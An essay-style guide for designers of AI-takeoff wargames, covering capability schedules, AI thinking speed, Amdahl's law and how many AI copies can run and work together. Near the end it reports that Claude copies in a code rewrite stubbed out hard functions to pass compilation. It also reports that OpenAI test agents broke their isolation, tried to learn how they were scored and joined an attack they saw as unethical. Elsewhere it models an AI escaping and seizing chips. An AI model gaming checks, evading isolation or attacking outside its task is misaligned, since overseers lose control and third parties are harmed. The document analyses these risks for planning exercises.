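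Those who expect an explosion can reply that researchers don't have to test everything at full scale. If an experiment a thousandth of the size gives a reliable answer, the same chips can run a thousand times as many. Whitfill and Wu assume that this advantage stays constant, but an AI with better research taste might learn more from small experiments than people do. Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project adds that a company with a huge supply of AI labour could switch to research that needs fewer experiments.

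Sceptics can answer with evidence that small experiments miss important effects. Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic improvements have helped large models much more than small ones. If so, an AI could discover an excellent algorithm and still have to wait for enough chips to benefit from it.

The data are too limited to settle this. Whitfill and Wu have 27 observations, each covering one company in one year, and they had to assume that every company's research computing was always a third of its training computing. If that ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong, and the second could be badly wrong. The first estimate also depends on how they calculate the price of computing. A different method lowered it from 2.58 to 0.89, just below the threshold between the two cases, although they describe the results as similar.

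It is safer to write one schedule for each case and play both.

### Where the AI starts

If a game begins in the present, its designer needs to know how capable AI already is. The best-known measure is METR's *time horizon*, the length of task that an AI completes in half of its attempts. METR measures length by the time a skilled person would need, so an AI with a speed ratio of 20 might finish a 16-hour task in 48 minutes.

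METR estimated that an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had a time horizon of at least 16 hours. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026) warns that values above 16 hours are unreliable with METR's current tasks. A designer can start from 16 hours, but should treat it as a minimum for the strongest systems.

The growth rate is just as uncertain. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026), METR found that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, compared with about every seven months over 2019–2025. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) gives roughly four months. From 16 hours, the three rates lead to these horizons:

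| Time from the start | Doubling every 89 days | Every 4 months | Every 7 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 33 hours | 27 hours | 22 hours |
| 6 months | 66 hours | 45 hours | 29 hours |
| 9 months | 135 hours | 76 hours | 39 hours |
| 12 months | 270 hours | 130 hours | 52 hours |

After a year of growth at the fastest rate, the AI can handle a project of almost seven working weeks, compared with little more than a week at the slowest rate. A designer who uses one of the faster rates shouldn't also apply a research multiplier to it, because recent growth already includes some help from AI. The AI Futures Project corrected a related mistake in its own model, which had assumed that people were achieving the present pace of progress without AI's help.

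AI may be improving more slowly at real work than on tests. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam cites internal OpenAI data on the length of research tasks that the company's AI completes 80% of the time. Between June and October 2026, that length grew far more slowly than METR's trend or *AI 2027* would suggest. Real projects are messier than tests, which favour tasks that a computer can mark as right or wrong. The data covers only four months at one company, but it is a good reason to include a slow schedule.

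There is more direct evidence about the research multiplier. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic's own models made the ratings. The share also isn't a multiplier, since Claude might lead the easier quarter of the work. METR has estimated the multiplier more directly. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR thinks Anthropic is progressing about twice as fast as in the past, would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and attributes perhaps 80% of the acceleration to AI. These estimates imply a multiplier of about 1.7.

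A multiplier of 1.7 doesn't mean that progress will keep speeding up by itself. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) found that this would require AI research to become at least 15% more productive with each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. They calculated a gain of only about 9% per point, by taking Anthropic engineers' own estimate that Claude made them four times as productive and spreading it over the 16 points that Claude had gained since February 2025. They consider even 9% an overestimate.

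The 15% threshold is uncertain because it assumes that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, and Cunningham and colleagues also list an estimate of ten times. That would lower the threshold to about 7%, and the 9% would be enough. But companies may now be increasing their research effort faster than the calculation assumes, which would raise the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback is getting stronger and don't rule out a self-sustaining acceleration soon.

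The dated predictions in *AI 2027* offer another check. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) described a takeoff from full automation of coding to superintelligence within 2027. That was their single most likely year, though their median dates were somewhat later. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the takeoff would last from late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland and Kokotajlo later raised the figure to about 75%, and the August update gave a range of 70–90%.

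In November, Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI's contribution to the pace of research was five months ahead of the scenario. Both results can be right because the earlier grades averaged many kinds of prediction, while the November one concerns only the multiplier. However, both come from the people who wrote the scenario, and the November one depends on METR's rough estimate. They support starting an exercise with a multiplier near 2, but not copying *AI 2027*'s timeline.

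### Why one overall level misleads

Describing the AI's overall capability with a single number, such as "level 7", will lead players to assume that an AI that programs better than anyone also negotiates better than anyone. Cunningham and colleagues think it more likely that, in the near term, progress will accelerate only in a narrow set of abilities, such as programming and mathematics, where a computer can easily check the answer. An AI could become extraordinarily good at improving algorithms while its effect on the rest of the economy grew slowly.

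AI is also uneven at AI research. In results that Anthropic and OpenAI published in 2026, models generally beat people who had eight to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, but they often failed at complex debugging. Cunningham and colleagues show how such gaps could produce a stall followed by a growth spurt. As with Amdahl's law, if AI can improve only one of two equally costly processes in training a model, training can never become more than twice as efficient. The AI then seems to stall until it learns to improve the other process. Wargame designers can include such a stall in the schedule to see whether players use the time or decide that the danger has passed.

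*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates gains in efficiency, which get more AI research out of the same computing power, from gains in capability, which let AI do tasks that only people could do before. In a game, a research success that improves efficiency should give the AI more copies, while one that improves capability should give it new abilities. Stealing an efficient algorithm would not necessarily make a player's AI better at strategy.

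### The running example

The schedule below is for an invented AI with a speed ratio of 20 and 50,000 copies, in an exercise with three-month rounds. These numbers and everything else in the schedule are illustrative. The speed ratio and the number of copies stay the same unless a rule changes them, so that players can see what each contributes. The first column counts months of ordinary progress since the start of the game.

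| Months of progress | Software and AI research | Dealing with people | Physical work |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Finishes two-day projects about half the time | Drafts messages for people to check | Relies on people |
| 12 | Finishes week-long projects, while people choose the direction | Handles routine negotiations | Gives instructions to workers |
| 24 | Finishes month-long projects and chooses most experiments | Argues as well as a good lawyer | Runs warehouses that are already automated |
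| 48 | Finishes year-long projects and outperforms every human researcher | Negotiates as well as an experienced diplomat | Designs machines for people to build |
| 90 | Far surpasses every human researcher | Outperforms every human negotiator | Runs automated factories once they exist |

The project lengths roughly follow the slow trend, in which the horizon doubles every seven months. By the last row, this trend would give a horizon of nearly 60 working years, which is no longer useful to players. The AI Futures Project has the same difficulty and isn't sure that any finite horizon corresponds to full automation of coding. For a very capable AI, the schedule therefore has to describe what the AI can do instead of giving a horizon.

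The exercise comes in two versions, one for each side of the dispute about computing power. Both start with a research multiplier of 2. In the compute-limited version, the multiplier stays at 2, so the AI makes six months of progress in every round and reaches the 24-month row after a year. In the accelerating version, the multiplier doubles each round, from 2 to 4, 8 and 16, so the AI makes 6, 12, 24 and 48 months of progress and reaches the 90-month row, also after a year.

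Suppose that at the start of round three the government shuts down half of the company's computers, and the game master halves the multiplier from then on. In the compute-limited version, the AI ends the year at 18 months of progress instead of 24. In the accelerating version, it ends at 54 instead of 90. The shutdown sets the AI back six months in the first version and three years in the second, but in the second it still ends the year better at research than any human.

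## Representing faster thinking

In the running example, the AI has a speed ratio of 20, so one copy does 20 minutes of a person's thinking in one minute. How much the AI gets done in a three-month round also depends on how many copies are running and how long each one waits for the rest of the world.

### What the speed ratio measures

The speed ratio is easy to confuse with *throughput*, the total output of all copies together. AI developers measure output in *tokens*, pieces of text that average about three-quarters of an English word. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming* estimates that the chips available at the end of 2025 could produce between 500 million and 20 billion tokens per second from a model like the Chinese Kimi K2.6, depending on how much text each request involved. Doubling the number of chips would double throughput without making any copy faster.

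The highest quoted speed ratios come from comparing hardware. Synapses typically fire between one and 100 times a second, while the clock in an AI chip ticks about a billion times, which seems to make AI millions of times faster. *Processor clock speeds are not how fast AIs think* rejects this comparison because a single tick is too short for any useful computation. On Nvidia's A100 chip, reading from or writing to a small, fast memory on the chip takes about 30 ticks, and a language model needs a long series of large calculations to produce each token.

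Comparing how fast models and people produce words is more reasonable, though it requires an assumption about how fast people think. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*, equates 500 words per second with 50 times human thinking speed, which implies that a person thinks at 10 words per second. He also treats 230 tokens per second as roughly 20 times human speed, which implies 11.5 tokens per second for a person. The table applies the 11.5-token baseline to speeds from Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* in late October 2026. The Intelligence Index is the leaderboard's combined score on a set of difficult tests.

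| Model | Intelligence Index | Tokens per second | Implied speed ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 59 | 83 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 58 | 97 | 8 |
| GPT-6 Astra (max) | 57 | 79 | 7 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 (max) | 36 | 234 | 20 |
| K2 Horizon 375B | 18 | 681 | 59 |
| Celeris-1 | No score | 1,663 | 145 |

On this baseline, the strongest models are only seven or eight times as fast as a person. Claude Haiku 5.5 already reaches the 20-times speed used in the running example, but it is much less capable. A game that begins in the present shouldn't give an AI both the intelligence of the model in the first row and the speed of the model in the last.

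The ratios in the table depend heavily on the human baseline. Scientific American's *The Unbelievable Slowness of Thinking* puts the output of human thought at 10 bits per second, about the pace of a conversation. People speak at about 2.5 words per second, a quarter of Dean's figure, so using speech as the baseline makes every ratio about four times as high and raises Claude Opus 5.5 from 8 to around 30.

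Future models could be much faster. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* starts from a test in which a language model on specialised chips completed a programming task in about 1.5 seconds, and suggests that better software and hardware together might cut this to 10 milliseconds. This is speculation, but it makes a factor of 20 look modest for the later rounds of a takeoff. The company running the AI can also trade speed against the number of copies it runs.

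### Why tokens per second mislead

Two models can produce text at similar speeds and still take very different amounts of time to finish a task. When Artificial Analysis (2026) tested GPT-6 Astra in September, the model tied with Claude Fable 5.1 on the Intelligence Index but used 27,000 output tokens per task, compared with Fable's 78,000. At the speeds on the October leaderboard, Astra would write for just under six minutes per task and Fable for 20 minutes. Astra would therefore finish 3.5 times as fast, even though it produces tokens only about 1.2 times as fast.

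The number of steps a model takes also affects how long a task takes, especially if the model has to wait for a program to run or for something else after each step. On a set of office tasks, Astra took 24 steps per task and Fable took 60. However, Astra scored lower on these tasks than its predecessor, which took 45, so taking fewer steps isn't always an improvement.

A model can also spend a long time thinking before it answers. Claude Opus 5.5 takes almost 11 minutes to begin its answer at its strongest setting, where it scores 58, and less than five seconds at its lowest, where it scores 35. The lowest setting produces slightly fewer tokens per second, so a designer who looked only at that number would wrongly conclude that the model answers more slowly at that setting.

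In the *AI 2027* scenario, token counts eventually stop working as a measure of thinking speed because an AI passes its internal states directly from one step of its thinking to the next, without first putting them into words. Such an AI could think quickly while writing almost nothing. A token carries about 17 bits of information, and Kokotajlo and colleagues estimate that this method could carry over 1,000 times as much.

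A better way to set the ratio is to divide the time a skilled person needs for a task by the time one copy needs to do it equally well, excluding any time either spends waiting. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) makes a similar distinction when it defines a superhuman coder, which must finish coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer but doesn't have to write or think 30 times as fast. It reports that the AIs in METR's tests were roughly five times as fast as people on average. That figure comes from early 2025 models on tasks chosen for testing, so it is a rough starting point for a game set later.

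### How much fits into a round

The amount of thinking that one copy can do in a round is

thinking time = *s* × *T*

where *s* is the speed ratio and *T* is the length of the round. In the running example, 20 times three months is 60 months, or five years. This assumes that the copy never stops. Five years without sleep or weekends is about 44,000 hours, or nearly 22 years of full-time work for a person. The running example credits each copy with only five years of ordinary work, so it errs on the low side.

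Most projects involve some waiting, so thinking time alone doesn't determine when they finish. Suppose a project would take people 100 days, with 80 days of thinking and 20 days of waiting for deliveries, test results or other people's replies. An AI with a speed ratio of 20 reduces the thinking to four days, but the 20 days of waiting remain. It therefore finishes the project in 24 days, about 4.2 times as fast as people would.

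This is Amdahl's law again, with waiting in place of the work that processors can't share. If *w* is the share of the original project that people spend waiting, the project runs faster by a factor of

1 / (*w* + (1 − *w*)/*s*).

With *w* at 0.2, even an infinitely fast AI could finish the project only five times as fast. Doubling the running example's speed ratio to 40 would raise the factor from 4.2 to 4.5, while halving *w* would raise it to 6.9. Players who understand this will probably spend less effort on making the AI think faster and more on finding projects with little waiting.

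The next table shows what happens to projects that would take people a year. The examples and their shares of waiting are illustrative.

| Project | Share spent waiting | Factor at *s* = 20 | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem | 0 | 20 | 18 days |
| Writing software with quick tests | 0.05 | 10.3 | 5 weeks |
| Searching a company's systems for weaknesses | 0.2 | 4.2 | 2.9 months |
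| Developing a new machine | 0.5 | 1.9 | 6.3 months |
| Negotiating a treaty | 0.8 | 1.2 | 9.7 months |

The AI is the same in every row, but it finishes the theorem in the third week of a round and the treaty three rounds later. People can also make the AI wait longer on purpose. In *AI 2027*, humans need several days to check what the AI does in a day. If a company made its AI wait for approval so often that *w* rose from 0.2 to 0.5, the factor would fall from 4.2 to 1.9. A good exercise lets the human players choose to slow the AI this way and face the pressure to reverse that decision.

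In *AI 2027*, a company has the equivalent of 50,000 of its best programmers working at 30 times normal speed, but its algorithms improve only four times as fast. By Amdahl's formula, this would mean that about 22% of the work doesn't get faster. The match with the running example's 20% isn't strong evidence for either number, since the scenario also allows for the diminishing value of extra programmers. In the scenario's notes, Kokotajlo and Lifland call the fourfold figure an uncertain best guess. They add that overall AI progress would only about double, because roughly half of past progress came from using more computing power.

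The running example's research multiplier already includes the effect of faster thinking on AI research, so game masters should use Amdahl's formula only for projects other than AI research. Otherwise, players who spend their five years of thinking on improving the AI receive the same advantage twice.

### Giving the AI's players more time

In Kokotajlo's role-playing sketch, the AI's players can pause the game at any time to talk for as long as they want and ask the game master about the setting. The rule works well in conversations and emergencies. If a guard walks towards the power switch, the players can discuss what to say to him before he takes another step.

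However, an unlimited pause makes the AI infinitely fast. At a speed ratio of 20, a ten-minute discussion should take 30 seconds of game time, and the guard may reach the switch in that time. The game master can correct this by dividing the length of the discussion by the speed ratio and moving the game's clock forward by the result. At a ratio of 10,000, the same discussion would take 0.06 seconds, so the game master could ignore the delay.

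Pauses also work better in some formats than others. In *The Treacherous Turn*, the game master plays all the humans, so no opponent gains from a pause. In the AI Futures exercise, a pause would give the president and the company's managers as much time to think as the AI. To prevent this, the organisers would have to send the AI's player to another room and keep the game going for everyone else, or give the humans a separate task.

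A chess clock avoids this problem by limiting each side's time. Breaking Defense reported that one suggestion in the Army War College's discussions was to time the moves and give the AI's side longer for each. To match the running example, the AI's team could have an hour per turn and the human team three minutes.

The clock preserves the right ratio of thinking time but gives both sides far too little of it. The three minutes represent three months in which real ministers could call experts, commission studies and change their minds. Players with three minutes will often choose the first idea that sounds sensible, so the AI may win only because the exercise made the humans careless. The AI's team may run out of ideas after 20 minutes and spend the rest of its hour refining a plan it has already chosen.

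A milder difference is usually better, such as 30 minutes for the AI and 15 for the humans. This puts the humans under some pressure but leaves them time for a proper discussion. The game master can represent the rest of the AI's speed through what the AI produces. To find out whether time pressure decided the result, the organisers can ask the human players afterwards what they would have done with another ten minutes. If most would have reversed an important decision, the exercise tested their ability to work in a hurry more than their strategy.

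### Letting the AI act sooner

Another suggestion from the War College is to delay one side's information and orders, which gives the AI's side an advantage without requiring anyone to think quickly. The AI's side sees where the pieces are now and moves them at once, while the other side sees where they were a turn or two ago and its orders take a turn or two to have effect. Breaking Defense explains the delayed orders as a way to represent staff work. Turning a commander's plan into routes, timetables and fuel deliveries takes people a long time, and an AI could do much of it quickly.

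If both delays are one turn long, the human side decides in turn five using information from turn four, and its forces move in turn six. The AI's player can exploit this without being especially clever, because even an ordinary move may succeed before the humans can respond. The organisers can strengthen the effect by putting the human commander and subordinates in separate rooms and having an umpire deliver every message a turn late, while the AI's team talks freely around one table.

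This rule captures the experience of always reacting too late better than a chess clock does, but the length of the delay depends on the length of the round. A one-turn delay is plausible in a battle with one-hour turns. In the running example, it would mean that a government needs three months to order a data centre to shut down, when a determined government might do it in a day. For exercises with long rounds, it is better to let the AI's orders take effect first within the same round and save full-round delays for decisions that take months, such as passing a law.

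Delayed orders can also make the AI faster at things that don't depend on thinking. For example, the AI's tanks might cross the map in one turn while the humans' tanks need two, even though faster planning doesn't make a tank drive faster. The umpire should delay only the decision and then apply the same travel times to everyone. A warning sign is that human players start giving vague orders, such as "defend everything", because they expect the situation to change before specific orders can be carried out.

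A designer can also give the AI several moves for each human move. This lets the AI try something, see what happens and adjust before anyone responds, an advantage that delayed orders don't fully capture. *LLMs Can Be Faster Than You Think* mentions a robotic hand that needs no strategy to win every game of rock-paper-scissors, because a high-speed camera lets it see its opponent's choice in time to change its own. Similarly, the *StarCraft*-playing AI AlphaStar could control its units faster than any person, so its researchers limited its speed to stop it from winning through speed alone.

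If the AI in a wargame takes 20 moves for every human move and any move can build a factory, it will have 20 factories before its opponents have one. The extra moves should therefore cover only actions that involve little waiting, such as sending messages, writing code or changing a plan. Even then, 20 moves are too many for most games. If each ruling takes three minutes, the game master needs an hour for the AI's part of the round while everyone else watches. Four moves would be more practical, and would roughly match the 4.2-fold speedup for a project with 20% waiting.

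### Granting finished work

None of these rules lets a player do five years of work. In a half-hour round of the AI Futures exercise, a player can decide what a fast AI should work on, but can't write its software or design its machines. If the game master insists on seeing the work, the AI will seem much less capable than it should. For example, if the player plans to "find a weakness in the network" and the game master asks which weakness, the plan will fail because the player isn't a hacker.

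The game master therefore has to grant finished work by rule. Kokotajlo's sketch does this in the simplest way, by instantly granting a year's worth of research, such as the design of a 3D-printable gun. The players don't have to do the engineering, but someone still has to print and test the gun, and the design may fail the first time.

Instant results also take away the other side's chance to respond. An AI that goes from an idea to a working weapon during one pause never orders parts, asks for access or runs a test that someone might notice. Players will soon learn to ask for bigger products, because these arrive just as quickly. If the human players keep hearing about each project only after it has succeeded, the game master is probably granting results too quickly.

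More thinking time doesn't remove the limits in the capability schedule either. At the start of the running example, the AI finishes two-day projects about half the time. A single copy could attempt about 2,700 of them in one round, but it still couldn't be relied on to finish one five-year project, because an AI that goes off track after a few days of work won't necessarily recover by working faster.

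A workable rule needs only a few estimates. The player says what the AI is trying to produce and why. The game master estimates how long a skilled person would need, checks that the schedule allows projects of that length, and decides how much of that time would be spent waiting. Amdahl's formula then gives the delivery date.

Suppose the AI in the running example can now finish year-long projects, according to its schedule, and its player wants a list of the weak points in a power company's systems. The game master decides that a skilled person would need a year, and would be waiting for access and replies for a fifth of that time. The AI does the 9.6 months of thinking in about two weeks, but it still has to wait more than ten weeks, so the list arrives a few days before the end of the round. In the meantime, the power company's staff may notice unusual requests, and the human players may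 decide to investigate.

The game master's estimates are still guesses, and a generous one can decide the game. If the same project involved 50% waiting, it would take 6.3 months and arrive early in the round after next, giving the humans another full round to respond. Before play begins, the game master should write down the length and share of waiting for common projects, ideally with help from someone who has done similar work. Otherwise, the game master will be tempted to choose whichever delivery date makes the better story.

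## Representing many copies working together

Having many copies lets an AI run many projects at once, which is a separate advantage from the speed at which it finishes each one. To write a rule for copies, a designer has to estimate how many copies the AI's chips can run and how much each one adds to the work of the others.

### How many copies the chips can run

The number of copies is the chips' total output divided by the output of one copy:

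*N* = total tokens per second / tokens per second for each copy

In the running example, the company's chips produce 10 million tokens per second, enough to run 50,000 copies at 200 tokens per second each. If a person thinks at about 10 tokens per second, each copy has a speed ratio of 20. The chips could instead run a million copies at 10 tokens per second each, but none would think faster than a person.

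On real chips, making each copy faster reduces the number of copies by a larger factor. To produce a token, a chip has to read the model's parameters from its memory, and one reading can serve many copies at once. The chip also has to read a separate record of what each copy is working on. Dean calculates the tradeoff for a hypothetical model with 10 trillion parameters, running on 1,000 of the chips he expected an AI company to have in 2027. The company could run 440,000 copies at 45 tokens per second or 1,000 copies at 1,350. The second option makes each copy 30 times as fast but runs only 1/440 as many, so total output falls from about 20 million tokens per second to 1.35 million.

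Output falls because fewer copies share each reading. When 440 copies share a chip, the chip reads about 36 gigabytes per token produced. When ten copies share a model spread over ten chips, the chips read 530 gigabytes per token. Spreading the model over even more chips would eventually waste time sending data between them.

Running more copies at lower speed also has a limit. A slow copy needs as much memory as a fast one, so once the memory is full, halving every copy's speed doesn't make room for more. The million slow copies in the running example might therefore not fit on the chips. Calculation can also become the limit before memory does. Epoch AI estimates serving times by taking whichever is slower, calculation or reading from memory.

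Few players will want to work through this during a game, so the AI's player can instead be offered two or three combinations of speed and number of copies at the start of each round. Drawing a straight line between Dean's two extremes on a logarithmic chart gives a rough rule that doubling the speed cuts the number of copies to about 30%. The AI in the running example could then choose between 50,000 copies at a speed ratio of 20 and about 14,000 at a ratio of 40.

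### Estimates for real companies

In 2022 Holden Karnofsky, who then helped run the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, argued in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that AI systems could overpower humanity through numbers, even if none of them were smarter than a person. Because training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. A company that finds a way to train human-level AI with less computing power will own fewer chips when it succeeds, so it will start with fewer copies.

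The estimates behind *AI 2027* are much lower. Dean's quarterly table has 300,000 copies at the start of 2027 and 600,000 at the end, although his summary gives about a million superintelligent copies for the end of the year. The numbers are low partly because the company in the scenario uses only 6% of its computing power to run AI researchers. Dean thinks a larger share would leave them without enough computing power for experiments. An AI carrying out cyberattacks instead of research wouldn't need to reserve computing power for experiments, so if it seized all of the company's chips, it could run several times as many copies.

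In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated how many human workers OpenAI's chips could match on tasks that AI could already do. It put GPT-5's output at about 19 trillion tokens a day. A person who thinks at 380 words per minute for eight hours produces the equivalent of about 240,000 tokens, so by this measure GPT-5 would match 80 million workers. But GPT-5 needed between 100,000 and a million tokens for software tasks that took people an hour, which would reduce the figure to between 2.4 and 24 million. Epoch AI combined the two methods into a median estimate of 7 million digital workers, with a 90% confidence interval from 400,000 to around 300 million.

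The number of equivalent workers is different from the number of copies. Spread over a full day, 19 trillion tokens is 220 million per second, which 1.1 million copies could produce at the running example's 200 tokens per second. Each copy can do the thinking of 60 workers, because it thinks 20 times as fast as a person and works three eight-hour shifts a day. Epoch AI's methods would make the running example's 50,000 copies equivalent to between about 110,000 and 3.6 million workers. A designer can use either the number of copies or the number of equivalent workers, but multiplying the 3.6 million workers by the speed ratio would count the AI's speed twice.

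In a game where the AI escapes from its company, the world total matters more. According to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*, the memory shipped through 2027 could run 33 to 171 million agents at once on frontier models, or billions on efficient open models. An AI that seized 1% of that memory would have room for at least 330,000 copies.

The number of copies can also grow during a game. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that the capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, compared with 2.6-fold for computing power. If the number of copies also grew 4.6-fold a year, the running example's 50,000 copies would become about 73,000 after one round and 230,000 after a year. But much of this growth comes from new chips, so it should slow if the human players stop deliveries.

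### Why copies do not add up

A common way to allow for diminishing returns is to raise the number of copies to a power below one:

effective labour = *N*ᵇ

The exponent *b* plays the same role here as in the research equation. In the running example, 50,000 copies do as much as 224 copies would if their work added up perfectly when *b* is 0.5, and as much as 1,950 would when *b* is 0.7.

The next table multiplies effective labour by the speed ratio, which gives the equivalent number of people for work that involves no waiting.

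| Copies | Speed ratio | Equivalent at *b* = 0.5 | Equivalent at *b* = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 15,800 |
| 50,000 | 20 | 4,470 | 38,900 |
| 14,000 | 40 | 4,730 | 31,900 |

A million copies at human speed do much worse than 50,000 fast ones, even though both produce the same number of tokens. Whether the AI should go further and give up most of its copies to reach a ratio of 40 depends on *b*. Game masters should use this formula, like Amdahl's, only for projects other than AI research.

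No one knows the right value of *b* for AI agents. Trammell (2026) writes in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that researchers have barely studied how much AI research can happen in parallel. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and a fixed time to solve it. The results would show when additional agents start to duplicate one another's work or get in the way. Until someone has run such tests on many kinds of work, a designer should run the game with both a low and a high value.

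The simplest reason to expect a value below one is that copies may duplicate each other's work. Unlike a second car factory, which doubles output, a second research team adds almost nothing if it discovers the same algorithm as the first. Fifty thousand identical copies with the same instructions will tend to try the same ideas first, so someone has to give them different tasks.

They will also make the same mistakes. Trammell imagines every copy of Claude Fable 5 being as clever as Einstein, and suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein and one Bohr. If each reviewer has a 20% chance of missing a flaw in a plan, five reviewers who make independent mistakes would all miss it about once in 3,000 times, while five copies that make the same mistakes would all miss it one time in five.

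If an attack has a 10% chance of success and 20 copies of an AI try it, separate dice rolls give the AI an 88% chance that at least one succeeds. But if all 20 use the same method against the same defence, they will probably all succeed or all fail, so the game master should roll once for all of them.

Coordination also takes time away from the task, because copies have to read messages. Fifty thousand copies form about 1.25 billion pairs, far too many for every copy to stay in touch with all the others, so they need managers or a shared record of who is doing what.

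AI copies have advantages over a human organisation of the same size. Sotala lists quick copying and shared skills, and Trammell adds that AI researchers presumably won't leave to found a competitor. Trammell also expects easier coordination to cause a large one-off increase in the number of researchers who can usefully work together, and thinks developers could eventually make AI teams more varied than human ones.

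Even so, he argues that at any given time there is a ceiling on what more workers can achieve. No number of engineers with today's tools could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, install and test improvements. The formula *N*ᵇ has no such ceiling, so it becomes less believable as the number of copies grows. Better technology for dividing and combining work, such as software for coordinating teams of agents, raises the ceiling. If that technology improves as fast as the supply of AI researchers, an intelligence explosion can proceed as the usual models predict. If it improves more slowly, the explosion is slower or doesn't happen.

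Tasks that only people can do create another ceiling. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* derives the research capacity of a human staff that has unlimited AI labour but can automate only some of its tasks. If *L* is the staff's capacity without AI, *q* is the share of tasks that AI can do and *σ* is the elasticity of substitution between tasks (which has to be below 1), the limit is

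*L* / (1 − *q*)^(1/(1 − *σ*)).

With *σ* at 0.5 and 90% of tasks automated, even an infinite number of copies makes the staff only 100 times as productive. Automating 99% of tasks raises that limit to 10,000. An AI near the limit would raise productivity more by learning to do the remaining tasks than by running more copies.

Copies are much more useful when the AI has many separate things to do. If the AI in the running example puts all its copies on one project, it has the effective labour of 224 copies at *b* = 0.5. If it divides them into 500 teams of 100 on separate projects, each team has the effective labour of ten copies, and the total is 5,000. Some jobs split almost perfectly, such as writing a personal message to each of a million voters, and for these *b* should be close to 1.

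Waiting limits how much extra copies can speed up any single project. In the earlier example, one copy needed about two weeks of thinking and more than ten weeks of waiting to list the weak points in a power company's systems. A team of 100 copies would cut the thinking to a day and a half at *b* = 0.5, but the total time would fall only from 88 days to about 75. The AI's player would do better to have other teams investigate the water company and the telephone network at the same time.

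Diminishing returns also make the AI less vulnerable to losing copies. If the government shuts down half the chips, the number of copies falls to 25,000, but effective labour on a single project falls by only 29% at *b* = 0.5 and 38% at *b* = 0.7. The same shutdown halves the research multiplier in the capability schedule because AI research also loses computing power for experiments.

### Two large groups of agents in 2026

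Bun is a widely used set of tools for running JavaScript programs. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used Anthropic's Claude to translate the whole program, more than half a million lines of code, into another programming language, Rust. Sumner (2026) reports in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that he ran about 50 automated workflows over 11 days, with up to 64 copies of Claude working at once. He thinks a small team of engineers would have needed a year.

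About two minutes after the copies started on the full set of 1,448 files, some began using commands that set aside or erased changes the others hadn't saved yet. Sumner banned those commands and divided the copies among four separate working folders, with 16 in each. Later, one slow search could hold up the whole group for minutes because all the copies used the same disk.

For each piece of work, one copy wrote the code, two others looked for reasons why it was wrong, and a fourth made the corrections, so most of the copies were not writing new code. The reviewers saw only the changes, without the first copy's reasoning, which made them less likely to accept its justifications. But when Sumner asked for code that would compile, the copies developed a shared habit of replacing difficult functions with empty placeholders. He added a rule for the reviewers, and the problem stopped within a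 few hours, which is probably faster than a manager could change a habit in 64 people.

Translation is close to an ideal task for many copies, because the old program showed what each file should do and an existing set of tests with a million checks could be used to verify the new one. Sumner, who works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, spent three hours planning with Claude and tried the process on three files first. He then watched the workflows for most of the 11 days. A game master could use the case to justify a high *b* for work that comes with a clear plan and quick tests, but not for designing a new weapon or planning a coup.

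The other case involved far more agents, and no one had planned for them to work together. In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. About 1,200 found a way to communicate, and in less than a week they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Roughly 700 later took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test scored them. Many had tasks they could not complete honestly.

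The agents organised themselves to a surprising degree. One became a coordinator and sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. Others delegated parts of their assignments. They developed conventions for claiming work or telling others to stop, and some took risks with their own tasks to get information for the group. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that a single agent of similar ability probably couldn't have reached, even with much more time. This is some of the best available evidence that a large group of agents can achieve more than a single agent, though it comes from an accident rather than a controlled comparison.

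The group also had the problems that make *b* less than one. The coordinator complained about duplicated work, and the agents sometimes conflicted with each other. Activity fell sharply after the attack had failed to produce the information the agents wanted and many agents' runs had ended, including those of the attack's main coordinators. It is hard to tell how much losing the coordinators contributed to the drop, but a wargame could let the human players try to find and remove coordinators.

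Of the 533 agents that were active on the message board while the attack was growing, over 90% soon took part, although they recognised that it was unethical and outside their task. Agents looking for a way to cheat were more likely to find the board, so the share of all AI agents that would have joined may be lower. Wijk and colleagues were also limited to six days at OpenAI's offices. Still, a designer probably shouldn't assume that each copy will decide independently whether to join a plot.

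### More players or a crowd

The most obvious way to represent copies is to put more people on the AI's team. Breaking Defense reported that participants at the Army War College's conference suggested this to show that an AI can consider many options at once. It works best if the players first spend ten minutes apart and each write down a plan. If they begin with a discussion, they may all try to improve the first suggestion, and the team will consider hardly more options than one person would.

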